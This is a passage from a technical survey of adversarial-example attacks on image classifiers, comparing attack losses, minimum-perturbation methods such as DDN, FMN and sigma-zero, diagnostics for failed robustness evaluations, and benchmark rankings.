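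Retrying an attack on images where it failed lowers the measured accuracy even if the new loss is no better, because each retry is another chance to succeed. Lee and Chandrakasan allowed for this by giving the uncorrected PGD as many random starts as the corrected procedure used in total. On a small CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations during training) and an L∞ budget of 4/255, the correction reduced accuracy from 6.26% to 0.10% under PGD and from 28.66% to 9.93% under the one-step attack.

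The effect on PGD was largest for that network. For a larger CIFAR-10 network, the correction lowered the PGD accuracy only from 0.02% to 0%, and for a network trained on photographs of house numbers, from 4.06% to 3.73%. These results are from 2020, and the baselines used plain cross-entropy. A tester who already uses a logit-based loss avoids the underflow and shouldn't expect a comparable gain from this correction.

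### Losses that rescale the logits

The difference of logits ratio (DLR), introduced earlier, removes the margin's dependence on the scale of the logits. For an untargeted attack it is

DLR = (max{z_i : i ≠ y} - z_y) / (z_(1) - z_(3))

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies the numerator and the denominator alike, so the loss doesn't change. It has no exponentials and can't underflow in the way that cross-entropy does.

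DLR also has weaknesses. If the attack has succeeded and the true class ranks third, the numerator equals the denominator, so the loss is exactly 1 and the gradient is zero. This plateau is small and doesn't affect the count of successes, because it lies beyond the decision boundary. A denominator close to zero is a worse problem. Pintor and colleagues found this problem in a defence called deep neural rejection, which has an extra class for suspicious inputs and gives nearly equal scores to all classes far from its training data. The model's robust accuracy was 20% under Auto-PGD with DLR, but 2% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

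Yu and Xu keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits. Their loss, MIFPE (for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors"), is the cross-entropy of the logits T·z/Δ, where T is a constant set to about 1, not a distillation temperature. The gap inside the softmax is therefore always T, whatever the model's scale. The program treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so dividing by Δ adds no gradient term of its own. At the origin of the linear example, the gradient has length 0.27 with T = 1, compared with 0.033 for plain cross-entropy, and it stays at 0.27 after multiplying the logits by 100.

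Yu and Xu chose T = 1 because it worked. Yu later derived a value t* for each step and called the result T-MIFPE, with the T for "theoretical". The aim is to make the useful part of the gradient as large as possible relative to the rounding error. The right scale depends on whether the attack is targeted and on whether it has succeeded yet:

| Phase of the attack | Choice of t* |
|---|---|
| Untargeted, before success | Δ·B·(B - 1)/(-S) |
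| Untargeted, after success | The larger of 1 and λ·Δ/(z_(1) - z_y) |
| Targeted, before success | The larger of 1 and λ·Δ/(z_(1) - z_t) |
| Targeted, after success | Δ·B·(B - 1)/(-S) |

B is the sum of e^(t·(z_i - z_(1))/Δ) over all classes, S is the same sum with each term multiplied by z_i - z_(1), and λ is the underflow threshold, such as 103.28. Cross-entropy saturates in the two phases that use the formula with B and S. In those phases, a large scale pushes the softmax weights towards zero and a small scale shrinks the whole gradient, so the best value lies in between. In the other two phases, increasing the scale only helps, so t* is as large as possible without underflow.

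B and S both contain t, so the shared formula has to be solved for t. With two classes it reduces to t = 1 + e^(-t), which gives t of about 1.28 at every point of the linear example, close to the earlier guess of 1.

Yu compared the losses in untargeted 100-step PGD attacks, using the same step sizes and momentum for each loss. The "C&W" loss in these tests is the unclipped margin. The table shows robust accuracy in percent for three CIFAR-10 models at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The last column comes from AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks, which uses at least 4,900 steps.

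| Model | No attack | Cross-entropy | Unclipped margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| MMA | 83.28 | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |
| Uncovering limits, largest | 91.10 | 67.96 | 66.70 | 66.78 | 65.96 | 65.95 | 65.87 |

Neural level sets is the model with gaps in the thousands. Attacking it with cross-entropy reduces its accuracy by about two points, while attacking it with the margin loss reduces it by 41, so nearly all its apparent robustness came from the attack loss. Rescaling fixes cross-entropy almost completely, but rescaled cross-entropy has no advantage over the margin loss here. The two resulting accuracies, 40.07% and 40.12%, differ by five images out of 10,000.

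On the MMA model, the margin loss does about one point worse than plain cross-entropy. (MMA, or max-margin adversarial training, tries to push the decision boundary away from each training image.) Replacing cross-entropy with a logit difference therefore doesn't always help, and a careful tester runs both. More importantly, AutoAttack, the last number in that row, finds a robust accuracy about seven points below the best of the five losses, so something other than floating-point error is limiting all five.

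Yu and Xu attribute the margin loss's occasional underperformance to its use of only two logits at each step. To test this, they multiplied the logits by a factor large enough to make all but a chosen number of classes underflow, and found that PGD with cross-entropy grew stronger as more classes were included. But including more classes requires a smaller factor, which by their own account also changes the rounding error, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

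T-MIFPE's gains over MIFPE are small throughout, mostly a few hundredths of a percentage point. Yu tested only untargeted attacks, so half of the four-phase analysis has not been tested experimentally.

### Six indicators of a failed attack

The log shows what happened on one input. Pintor and colleagues turned the same kind of reading into six automatic checks for a whole evaluation:

| Indicator | When it fires | Suggested repair |
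|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient at the input is zero, or computing it causes an error. | Replace the faulty component with a differentiable stand-in when computing gradients. |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, over 100 random points within 0.001 of the input. | Average the loss over random changes. |
| Silent success | The last step fails, but an earlier one succeeded. | Return the best point of the run. |
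| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss. | Use more or larger steps. |
| Transfer failure | The input fools the stand-in model used for the attack but not the real one. | Build the whole defence into the attack. |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a limit on distance. | Change the loss. |

They recommend checking the first two on a few inputs before running the attack, because a faulty gradient makes the rest of the run pointless. With a hinge at κ = 0, testers should apply both only to correctly classified inputs, because on an input that starts on the plateau, the first gives a false alarm and the second divides by a loss of zero.

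The check for incomplete optimisation identifies attacks that stopped only because they ran out of steps. Lee and Chandrakasan describe a CIFAR-10 network trained with an excessive penalty on large weights. Its accuracy under five-step PGD was 7.11%, compared with 0.12% for the same network without the penalty. With 100 steps, its accuracy was below 0.1%. The penalty had slowed the attack without making the model robust, and a log would have shown the margin still rising at the fifth step.

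Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators by re-running published evaluations that other researchers had already shown to be wrong. They attacked k-winners-take-all, a defence that makes the loss surface extremely jagged, by averaging the loss over random changes, keeping the best point and adding steps. This reduced robust accuracy from 67% to 9%. Robust accuracy fell from 32% to 0% for a defence based on random image transformations, and from 48% to 0% for an ensemble when they ran PGD for 100 steps instead of the ten its designers had used. The indicators correctly flagged no problems on two models with sound evaluations. As Pintor and colleagues note, the absence of a flag doesn't prove that a model is robust.

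### A success that the program throws away

Silent success is the easiest of these failures to miss, because the gradient, the loss and the number of steps are all fine. The attack finds a successful input but continues past it and returns a final input that fails. This happened for 23 of the 100 images in the original evaluation of k-winners-take-all. Counting those images as successes would alone have lowered the robust accuracy from 67% to 44%.

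In 2022, Pintor and colleagues found this behaviour in the PGD code of the four most-used Python attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Torchattacks. AutoAttack has a related problem because it returns the original input when it fails, which misleads anyone who wants to try the failed attempts on another model.

The libraries may still behave this way. Cinà and colleagues reported the same behaviour in 2024 and found five programming errors in the attack code they tested. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which draws lessons from the same benchmark of 102 attack implementations, reports that versions of the same attack differ widely between libraries, some crash on particular inputs, and others mishandle class labels. It recommends auditing an implementation before relying on it.

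A toy model gives a quick test for this fault. It has a single input x between 0 and 1, and it gives the original class the logit 0 and the wanted class the logit 0.2 - |x - 0.5|. The attack starts at x = 0 with a budget of 1 and no random start, and takes ten sign steps of length 0.4 on cross-entropy. It moves to 0.4, where the margin is 0.1 and it succeeds, then to 0.8, where the margin is -0.1 and it fails. It then alternates between the two points and ends at 0.8. A library that returns the last point therefore reports a failure, while one that keeps the best point returns 0.4. A hinge with κ = 0 would miss the fault, because the attack would stay at 0.4 and the faulty library would pass.

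A tester can also avoid the fault without changing the library, by wrapping the model in code that records every input the attack tries. Cinà and colleagues do this in their benchmark. The wrapper should accept only points within the budget, since some attacks temporarily leave it. It should also rank successful points by margin or by distance, depending on the goal. Ranking them by a hinge loss with κ = 0 doesn't work, because all successful points then have the same loss.

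### Flat regions where the attack has failed

The last of the six indicators detects a harmful plateau, a flat region where, unlike on the hinge's plateau, no point succeeds. Pintor and colleagues call this a bad local minimum and test for it by removing the distance limit. Inputs of every class are then within reach, so an attack that still fails must be stuck. The mistyped κ = -1 from the linear example would trigger this check, because that attack stops moving before it has used its budget.

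In their tests, the indicator fired for defensive distillation on all ten images they checked. It also fired for a detector that its designers had attacked with plain, unnormalised steps, which hardly moved the input because the gradients were very small. Normalising the steps and taking more of them cut the detector's robust accuracy from 77% to 1%. Auto-PGD left it at 68% with the DLR loss but 3% with cross-entropy, which is another reason not to rely on a single loss.

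Pintor and colleagues also applied the check to six models with published robustness results, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard. It fired for all six, typically on two to five images out of ten, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable, which seems too strong. One of the six models was trained with extra unlabelled images, and in Yu's comparison its accuracy was 61.60% under PGD with cross-entropy and 59.53% under AutoAttack, so getting stuck on some images had evidently not inflated the estimate by much. When the check fires, there is good reason to try another loss, but the check doesn't measure how large the error is.

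### A full gradient in the wrong direction

An attack can also stall where the gradient is large and the loss isn't flat at all. In an untargeted attack, the gradient of the margin is the difference of two gradients, one for the highest wrong logit and one for the true logit:

∇m = ∇z_max - ∇z_y

When the two parts point in opposite directions, the attack follows the larger one. *Imbalanced Gradients* illustrates this with a single input coordinate that starts at 0 and may move by up to 2. At 0, moving right lowers the true logit, while moving left raises the wrong logit by a smaller amount. The attack therefore goes right and ends at +2, where the model is still correct, although it would have succeeded at -2. In the log, the margin is stuck below 0, the gradient is normal, and the input is at the edge of the budget, just as they would be for a robust model.

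To measure the conflict, the paper groups the coordinates where the two parts disagree by which part is larger. It sums the absolute values of ∇m in each group and divides the larger total by the smaller. A high ratio is a sign that robustness may be overestimated, but it doesn't predict by how much. A more direct test is to run PGD on z_max alone. On four defended models with high ratios, this attack beat the one on the full margin, even though it ignores the true class.

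Label smoothing is one cause. It trains the model towards a target that spreads some probability evenly over the wrong classes, which flattens their logits and shrinks their gradients. *Imbalanced Gradients* compares an undefended network trained with and without label smoothing. Without smoothing, PGD reduced accuracy to 0%. With smoothing, PGD reduced it only to 10.86%, but an attack designed for imbalanced gradients still reached 0%. That attack uses only one of the margin's two logits for its first 20 steps, then the full margin for the remaining 80. It alternates between the two logits from one restart to the next.

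The usual checks for a faulty gradient don't catch this problem. On the four models, PGD beat both the one-step attack and attacks that use no gradients, and random sampling of 100,000 points around each surviving image found no adversarial examples. PGD also succeeded on every image once it had no distance limit, so the unconstrained check of Pintor and colleagues would have missed the problem too. Restarts helped little. On a model called Adv-Interp, 100 restarts of 400 steps each lowered robust accuracy only from 72.48% to 70.70%, and momentum raised it slightly.

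On six of 17 defended models, the two-stage attack lowered robust accuracy by over two points more than the best of four single attacks did. MMA was one of the six, which may explain part of its gap to AutoAttack in Yu's comparison. Adv-Interp's robust accuracy fell from 73.05% under PGD to 45.07% under the two-stage attack. AutoAttack lowered it to 36.46% without treating the two logits specially, and an ensemble that included the two-stage attack reached 36.55%. The two-stage attack therefore adds little on this model for someone who already runs AutoAttack, though a single PGD run would overstate robust accuracy by a factor of about two.

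## Searching for the smallest perturbation

In a smallest-perturbation attack, the hinge's plateau is useful because once the attack succeeds, only the distance term affects the input, moving it back towards the original. The result depends on the constant c, which sets the weight of the hinge relative to the distance. If c is too small, the attack never succeeds, and if it is too large, the attack can overshoot or follow a poor path. Researchers have since designed several attacks that do not need c.

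### Why the hinge tolerates a large constant

In the linear example, the best direction from the origin is (0.6, 0.8), and at distance s along it the margin is 5s - 5. With κ = 0 and the squared distance, which Carlini and Wagner use in their Euclidean attack, the attack minimises

s² + c·max(5 - 5s, 0)

Before the boundary, the slope of this function is 2s - 5c, which is zero at s = 2.5c. If c is below 0.4, that point is before the boundary, so the attack converges there and fails. If c is at least 0.4, the slope is negative before s = 1 and positive after it, so the minimum is exactly s = 1, however large c is.

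Other losses are less forgiving. The table gives the distance at which each objective has its minimum.

| c | Hinge, κ = 0 | Softplus | Unclipped margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.23 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.54 | 25 |

The unclipped margin keeps its full gradient after the attack succeeds, so the attack ends at distance 2.5c, even when that is far past the boundary. Softplus, log(1 + e^(5 - 5s)), does much better because its slope shrinks beyond the boundary, but it gives the right distance only at c = 0.8. The attack fails at smaller values of c and overshoots at larger ones.

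The hinge's advantage is known in optimisation theory as exactness. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) defines a penalty function as exact at a locally optimal solution of the constrained problem if that solution is also a local minimum of the penalty function. At s = 1 the distance term has a slope of 2, and the hinge's kink lets it balance any slope between 0 and 5c, so every c of at least 0.4 works. Softplus has a single slope there, 2.5c, which equals 2 only at c = 0.8.

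For a squared Euclidean distance, the threshold for c is

2d / ‖∇m‖

where d is the distance to the nearest successful point and ∇m is the gradient of the margin there. This gives 2/5 = 0.4 in the example. Multiplying all the logits by ten divides the threshold by ten, while an input twice as far from the boundary needs twice the c. No single value therefore suits every input. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, plotted the best c that the attack found for each MNIST image, and the values ranged from 2^-11 to 2^5, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained models often needed a larger c, as one would expect if their decision boundaries are further away.

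### Chatter at the boundary

Exactness only says where the minimum is. Gradient descent with a fixed step size can't settle on a kink, because the slope there doesn't shrink as the input approaches. Take c = 2 and a step size of 0.05. Each update before the boundary replaces s with 0.9s + 0.5, and each update beyond it replaces s with 0.9s. From the origin, the distances are

0.5, 0.95, 1.355, 1.22, 1.10, 0.99, 1.39, ...

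The input crosses the boundary on the third step, and the distance term then pulls it back for three steps. At s = 0.99 the attack fails again, so the hinge pushes the input out to 1.39. The input keeps oscillating, with s between 0.9 and 1.4, for as long as the attack runs. If the attack stopped after six steps and returned its last point, it would report a failure, so it has to keep the closest successful point instead. After ten steps that point is at distance 1.013.

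With step size η, the input can overshoot the boundary by up to η·(5c - 2) and fall short of it by up to 2η. A step size of 0.005 narrows the range to between 0.99 and 1.04 but requires more steps. Lowering c to 0.5 cuts the largest overshoot from 0.4 to 0.025, but the first crossing then takes 16 steps instead of three. At c = 0.4, the smallest value with the right minimum, the input approaches the boundary slowly and never crosses it.

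Adam limits the length of each step whatever the value of c, but a large c still slows the return towards the original. With c = 200, the gradient has length 998 just before the boundary and 2 just after it. Adam divides by an average that still includes the large gradients for about a thousand steps, so the first steps back are a few hundred times shorter than α.

The back-and-forth movement also corrects a poor direction. Suppose an attack has crossed the boundary at (1.7, 0), where the margin is 0.1 and the distance is 1.7. The hinge alone would leave the input there. With the distance term, every update shrinks both coordinates by 10%, while the hinge moves the input only along (3, 4). The part of the displacement perpendicular to (3, 4) therefore shrinks on both sides of the boundary, from 1.36 to 0.17 in 20 steps. As the input crosses back and forth, it slides along the boundary towards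 (0.6, 0.8).

### Choosing the constant

Carlini and Wagner recommend using the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. They tested the hinge loss on MNIST with c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded once c exceeded 1, but the perturbations grew with c.

In the linear example the distance doesn't grow once c is past the threshold, so exactness alone can't explain the effect of a large c. Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that a large c makes the first steps too greedy. They move the input in whatever direction raises the margin most easily, almost regardless of distance, and it ends up at a more distant point on the boundary. A curved boundary can have many points where descent can settle, whereas a straight one has only one. The nearest successful point is still a minimum of the objective when c is large, but descent from the original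 input may no longer reach it.

The smallest successful c doesn't always give the smallest distance, but its distance was within 5% of the best in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%. Carlini and Wagner find this c with a modified binary search, which reruns the whole attack for each value. In the linear example, a search that starts at 0.01, multiplies by ten until the first success and then bisects would try 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.44, 0.38, 0.41 and 0.40. The third run already has its minimum at the right distance, so the six later runs only reduce the chatter.

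Something similar seems to happen on real networks. In *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019) ran the Carlini and Wagner attack with three, five and ten search steps. On MNIST, the attack succeeded within a Euclidean distance of 1.41 on 62.7%, 63.1% and 63.2% of images, respectively. Going from three steps to ten nearly tripled the running time, from 5.8 to 16 seconds per batch, but raised the success rate by only half a percentage point. A tester who is short of time can probably shorten the search over c first, provided that the first few values include one that is large enough.

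### Seven candidate losses

The hinge performed best of the seven losses that Carlini and Wagner compared on 1,000 random instances. For each instance, they ran 20 steps of binary search over c, with 10,000 iterations of Adam at each step. They report the MNIST results and say that the losses ranked in the same order on CIFAR.

The table shows the average Euclidean distance and the success rate, first for a random target class and then for the hardest one. The printed formula for f1 has the wrong sign, and the one for f5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so the table describes them in words.

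| Loss | Random target: distance | Success | Hardest target: distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 | 100% |
| f2: hinge on probabilities | 3.22 | 44% | 2.93 | 18% |
| f3: softplus on probabilities | 3.47 | 44% | 3.09 | 17% |
| f4: shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% | 3.55 | 24% |
| f5: negative log of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 | 100% |
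| f6: hinge on logits | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 | 100% |
| f7: softplus on logits | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 | 100% |

The short average distances for f2 are misleading because they include only successful attacks. For the hardest target, f2's average of 2.93 is taken over only the easiest 18% of cases.

The hinge and softplus nearly tie on logits and also on probabilities. Whether the loss has a true plateau therefore mattered little here, but the choice between logits and probabilities mattered a lot. The search over c probably explains the near tie. In the linear example, softplus is as good as the hinge at c = 0.8, and 20 search steps are enough to find such a value for each input. The hinge's tolerance to the choice of c matters more to an attacker who can't run the search.

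The hinge on probabilities fails because it is nearly flat where the attack starts. With two classes, its gradient has length 2·p_t·(1 - p_t)·‖∇m‖ until the attack succeeds. In the linear example, that length is 0.07 at the origin and 2.5 at the boundary. A c of 0.8 is enough to hold the input at the boundary, but small-step descent from the origin stalls before getting there unless c is above about 2.3. If the logits are multiplied by ten, the attack needs a c of nearly 10^18 to avoid stalling, while the hinge on the same logits needs a c of 0.04.

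Carlini and Wagner measured the same mismatch on their networks, where the average gradient was 2^-20 near the original image and 2^-1 at the closest adversarial example. For the attack to make any progress at first, c has to exceed the inverse of the initial gradient, about a million, but that value is far too large by the time the attack nears success. When they let c range from 10^-10 to 10^10, the average c for f4 was indeed 10^6.

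They attribute the two gradient figures to f1, but the argument fits f4 and the other losses on probabilities better. Targeted cross-entropy has nearly its full gradient before the attack succeeds, as the earlier table of gradient lengths shows, and attacks using f1 succeeded every time. With the slips corrected, f1 and f5 should differ only by a constant and give the same results, yet their distances for a random target differ by about a fifth. The paper doesn't make clear what the code computed for f1.

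The same experiment compared three ways of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. One of them, "clipped gradient descent", creates its own flat region because it clips pixel values only inside the loss and lets the values themselves grow without limit. Once a value is well above 1, changing it slightly doesn't affect the loss, so its partial derivative is zero and descent can't bring it back. For the hinge on logits with a random target, this method gave an average distance of 4.11, compared with 3.41 for projection.

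Carlini and Wagner chose a third method for their attack. They write each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimise w. This replaces the flat region with saturation, since tanh has a tiny slope for pixels near pure black or white. The saturation did little harm in the test, where the average distance was 3.47.

### Setting the distance by a rule

Rony and colleagues' decoupled direction and norm (DDN) attack removes the distance term and with it the constant c. Instead, it sets an allowed distance, which it multiplies by 1 - γ if the current input is adversarial and by 1 + γ otherwise, with γ = 0.05. It also takes a normalised gradient step on cross-entropy and rescales the perturbation to exactly the allowed distance. Finally, it returns the closest adversarial input it has found.

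In the linear example, DDN starts with an allowed distance of 1, which happens to be the answer, and then moves to 1.05, 0.9975, 1.0474, 0.9950 and so on. Each pair of steps multiplies the distance by (1 + γ)·(1 - γ) = 0.9975, so the oscillation now acts as a slow search for a smaller perturbation. After 39 steps, the closest success is at distance 1.001.

An attack of this kind does not need a plateau, because the rule already brings the input back after success. The loss only has to supply a direction, and a hinge with κ = 0 would supply none on the successful side of the decision boundary. About half the steps would then fail to improve the direction or would divide zero by zero.

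Rony and colleagues compared DDN with the Carlini and Wagner attack on 1,000 images from each dataset. The table shows the average Euclidean distance in untargeted attacks, with the number of gradient computations in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 9 searches of up to 10,000 steps | 1.396 (54,007) | 0.154 (36,009) | 0.469 (21,309) |
| Carlini and Wagner, 4 searches of 25 steps | 1.738 (100) | 0.192 (60) | 1.581 (63) |
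| DDN, 100 steps | 1.456 (100) | 0.150 (100) | 0.383 (100) |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.424 (1,000) | 0.148 (1,000) | 0.362 (1,000) |

All of these runs succeeded on every image, except that DDN with 100 steps succeeded on 99.6% of ImageNet images. The full Carlini and Wagner attack is slightly better than DDN on MNIST, but on ImageNet it took over 35 hours and found larger perturbations than DDN found in ten minutes. The short version with four searches does badly on every dataset, even though Rony and colleagues tuned its settings for each one and left DDN's fixed.

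Fast minimum-norm (FMN) extends the idea to other distances. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, separate it into two steps. One updates the allowed distance ε, and the other takes a normalised gradient step on the unclipped margin and projects the result into the allowed region. The projection only shortens perturbations that are too long, whereas DDN always rescales to the full length, which works poorly for sparse perturbations. The rule for ε has three cases:

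- If the attack has never succeeded, ε becomes the current distance plus the estimated distance to the boundary, -m/‖∇m‖ in the Euclidean case.
- If it has succeeded before but the current input fails, ε grows by a factor of 1 + γ.
- If the current input succeeds, ε shrinks by a factor of 1 - γ, or to the best distance so far if that is smaller.

The factor γ shrinks over the run, and so does the gradient step, which damps the oscillation around the boundary.

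On the linear example, the first estimate is 5/5 = 1, which is exactly right. But this puts the input on a tie, which doesn't count as success, and the estimated distance to the boundary is now zero, so ε stays at 1. DeepFool overshoots slightly to avoid the same problem. A real network is curved, and its margin is seldom exactly zero. The version of FMN in *HO-FMN* (2024), a later paper on tuning FMN's settings, starts with no limit on ε, so the first steps can carry the input past the boundary.

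With about 1,000 queries per run and settings tuned for each image, FMN found slightly smaller Euclidean perturbations than DDN on most models. The largest gap was on an adversarially trained MNIST model, where the median was 1.23 for FMN, 1.71 for DDN and 4.22 for the Carlini and Wagner attack. DDN did better on another robust MNIST model, with a median of 0.79 against FMN's 0.94. Pintor and colleagues suggest that flat regions and noisy gradients around the original images may hinder FMN's first steps on such models.

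The FMN paper gives the Carlini and Wagner formula with a minimum where the original has a maximum. With κ = 0, the printed loss is min(-m, 0), which is constant while the attack is failing and falls without limit after it succeeds. This puts the plateau before success instead of after it, so an attack using the printed formula would never leave the original input.

### Moving along the boundary

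MarginAttack, by Zhang and colleagues, uses the margin's sign instead of a rule for the distance. It alternates between a restoration move and a projection move. The restoration move treats the margin as linear and steps towards the boundary by the shortest route. Because the margin isn't clipped, this works from both sides of the boundary, so an input that has gone too far comes back. The projection move then brings the input closer to the original while keeping the margin roughly constant, which in the Euclidean case means moving along the boundary.

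In the linear example, one full restoration move from the origin reaches (0.6, 0.8). From (1.7, 0), a restoration move returns the input to the boundary, and the projection moves then shift it along the boundary line towards (0.6, 0.8). The last 20 moves are all restoration moves, and they end on the side where the attack succeeds because the boundary is defined with a small offset.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the attack converges to the nearest boundary point in a neighbourhood, if it gets close enough and the boundary there doesn't bend too sharply. They also assume that the margin's gradient has a minimum length near the boundary, which a hinge would violate on its plateau.

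MarginAttack fooled 66.3% of MNIST images within distance 1.41, against 63.2% for the best version of the Carlini and Wagner attack. It also ran faster, at 3 seconds per batch, but that timing covers a single start, while the 66.3% came from ten random starts. The ImageNet comparison is cleaner because MarginAttack had only one start there. It fooled 74.9% of images at a distance where the Carlini and Wagner attack fooled 71.0%.

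### Keeping the plateau without the constant

For attacks that change as few input values as possible, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, return to the hinge. Their attack, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, minimises

max(-m, 0) + (1 if the attack is failing, otherwise 0) + (1/d)·Σ δ_i²/(δ_i² + σ)

where d is the number of input values and σ is 0.001. The last term is a smooth count of the changed values, since each fraction is 0 for an unchanged value and close to 1 for a clearly changed one. The middle term has no gradient and only makes the loss jump at the boundary.

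The formula needs no tunable c because the attack divides the gradient by its largest component before every step. On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input values, the count term's gradient is never more than about 0.007 in any coordinate, so the hinge usually outweighs it while the attack is failing. On the plateau, only the count term's gradient is left, and the normalisation scales its largest component up to 1. The attack therefore takes full-length steps mainly toward misclassification while it is failing, and toward changing fewer input values once it succeeds. With an unclipped margin, the count term would remain a small correction even after success.

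The smooth count alone doesn't produce sparse changes, because it leaves many values slightly altered. After each step, σ-zero therefore sets changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the attack is succeeding and lowers it otherwise.

On a robust CIFAR-10 model, σ-zero changed a median of 32 values, compared with 52 for FMN. An older attack that starts from an already adversarial input came close, with 34, but took about 12 times as long, and up to about 200 times as long on ImageNet models. These results don't isolate the hinge's contribution. In the paper's ablation study, most of the sparsity came from resetting small changes, and the normalisation sped up convergence.

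### How the attacks rank

AttackBench compares attacks by how close they come to the smallest known perturbations. For each attack, Cinà and colleagues plot robust accuracy against the budget and measure the area under the curve, A. The score is

(A_none - A) / (A_none - A_best)

where A_none is the area if no attack ever succeeded and A_best is the area when every input gets the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found. They average this over several models and report it as a percentage. A score of 100 means that no other attack in the benchmark did better on any input, which is not quite the same as finding the true minimum.

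The table shows the leaders in the 2025 version. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. PDPGD is an attack that adjusts the weight between loss and distance as it runs.

| Distance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero (98.4), FMN (85.3) | σ-zero (99.8) |
| L1 | PDPGD (93.2), Auto-PGD (90.9) | Auto-PGD (98.0), PDPGD (97.3) |
| L2 | DDN and Auto-PGD (92.9 each) | DDN, targeted Auto-PGD (98.1) |
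| L∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD (97.6), Auto-PGD (97.5) | Targeted Auto-PGD (99.2), PDPGD (98.2) |

Only σ-zero has a large lead. For Euclidean distance on CIFAR-10, the first five attacks are within about two points of one another. Auto-PGD does well throughout, even though it is a fixed-budget attack. The benchmark runs it repeatedly to find the smallest budget that works. Whether an attack uses a fixed budget therefore matters less in practice than how well it searches. Several of the benchmark's authors helped design DDN, FMN and σ-zero, but the code is public, so others can check the ranking. Cinà and colleagues say they keep the leaderboard up to date, so the order may change.

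Nearly all of the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient or do something similar, and none keeps a fixed step size. This fits the linear example, in which the chatter shrinks only when the steps do. The loss may matter as well. Two versions of Auto-PGD scored 95.9 and 36.2 for Euclidean distance on ImageNet. The better one used DLR and the other used cross-entropy, though they may also differ in other ways.

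The Carlini and Wagner attack isn't in the top five under any distance, and its L∞ version is among the worst on CIFAR-10, with a score of 62.5. The ranking is somewhat unfair because AttackBench allows 2,000 forward and backward passes in total, while most versions of the attack use up to 10,000 steps for each value of c by default. A tester with plenty of time may still get good results from it. No attack scores 100 under any distance, so to find the smallest perturbation for each input, it makes sense to run several attacks and keep the smallest perturbation that succeeds.

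## Changing the loss to push past the decision boundary

An attacker who wants a confident or transferable adversarial example needs a loss that still rewards a larger margin after the attack has succeeded. The smallest change is to raise κ so that the plateau starts at a larger margin. Other changes remove the plateau, replace it with a slope that gradually flattens, or stop comparing the target class with the other classes. Most of the evidence comes from targeted attacks that have to transfer to another model. A new loss can raise their success rate considerably, but the usual explanation, that it keeps the gradient from vanishing, doesn't fit how these attacks take steps.

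### Raising κ

In the linear example, the plateau begins at distance 1 + κ/5, so each extra unit of κ lets the attack move 0.2 further before it stops. To also fool the second model from the earlier comparison, which has the same slopes but a decision boundary at distance 1.3, the result needs a margin above 1.5 on the first model, so κ = 2 is enough and κ = 1 may not be. However, the attacker can't see the second model and has to guess how large κ should be.

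In a smallest-perturbation attack, a high κ makes the perturbation larger. With κ = 5, the result lies at distance 2, twice the minimum, and the constant c has to be at least 0.8 instead of 0.4. A tester shouldn't report that distance as the model's robustness, because a perturbation half as long already changes its answer.

In a fixed-budget attack, the budget limits the distance, but it may be too small for the margin to reach κ. In the linear example, a budget of 1.5 is too small to reach κ = 5. This does no harm if the program counts every input with a positive margin as a success. If it counts only inputs whose margin reaches κ, it reports the successful attack at (0.9, 1.2) as a failure.

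Because κ is in units of logits, a value that worked on one model is a poor guide to another. A tester can first run the attack with the unclipped margin loss on a few dozen inputs and record the margin it reaches on each within the budget. A κ above the highest recorded margin has no effect on those inputs, and a κ well below the lowest stops the attack early on all of them.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, tried several values of κ in targeted transfer attacks. Success on other models generally rose with κ up to a point and then fell, while the loss without κ did about as well as the best settings. The fall is puzzling because the clip never acts when κ exceeds every margin the attack reaches, so the success rate should settle at the unclipped level rather than drop below it. The random image changes in their attack or a detail of the code may be responsible.

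### Removing the clip and the rivals

Removing the clip makes the loss the unclipped margin, -m, which has no κ to choose. In a fixed-budget attack, this has no drawback unless the attack is meant to stop early. In a smallest-perturbation attack, it can push the input far past the boundary, as the earlier comparison of losses with a distance penalty showed.

Zhao and colleagues went a step further and dropped the rivals too. Their logit loss is

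L = -z_t

and its gradient is -∇z_t, whatever the other classes do. It transferred better than the hinge at every κ they tried. Zhao and colleagues suggest that holding the other classes down is unnecessary for transfer and gets in the way of raising the target logit, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

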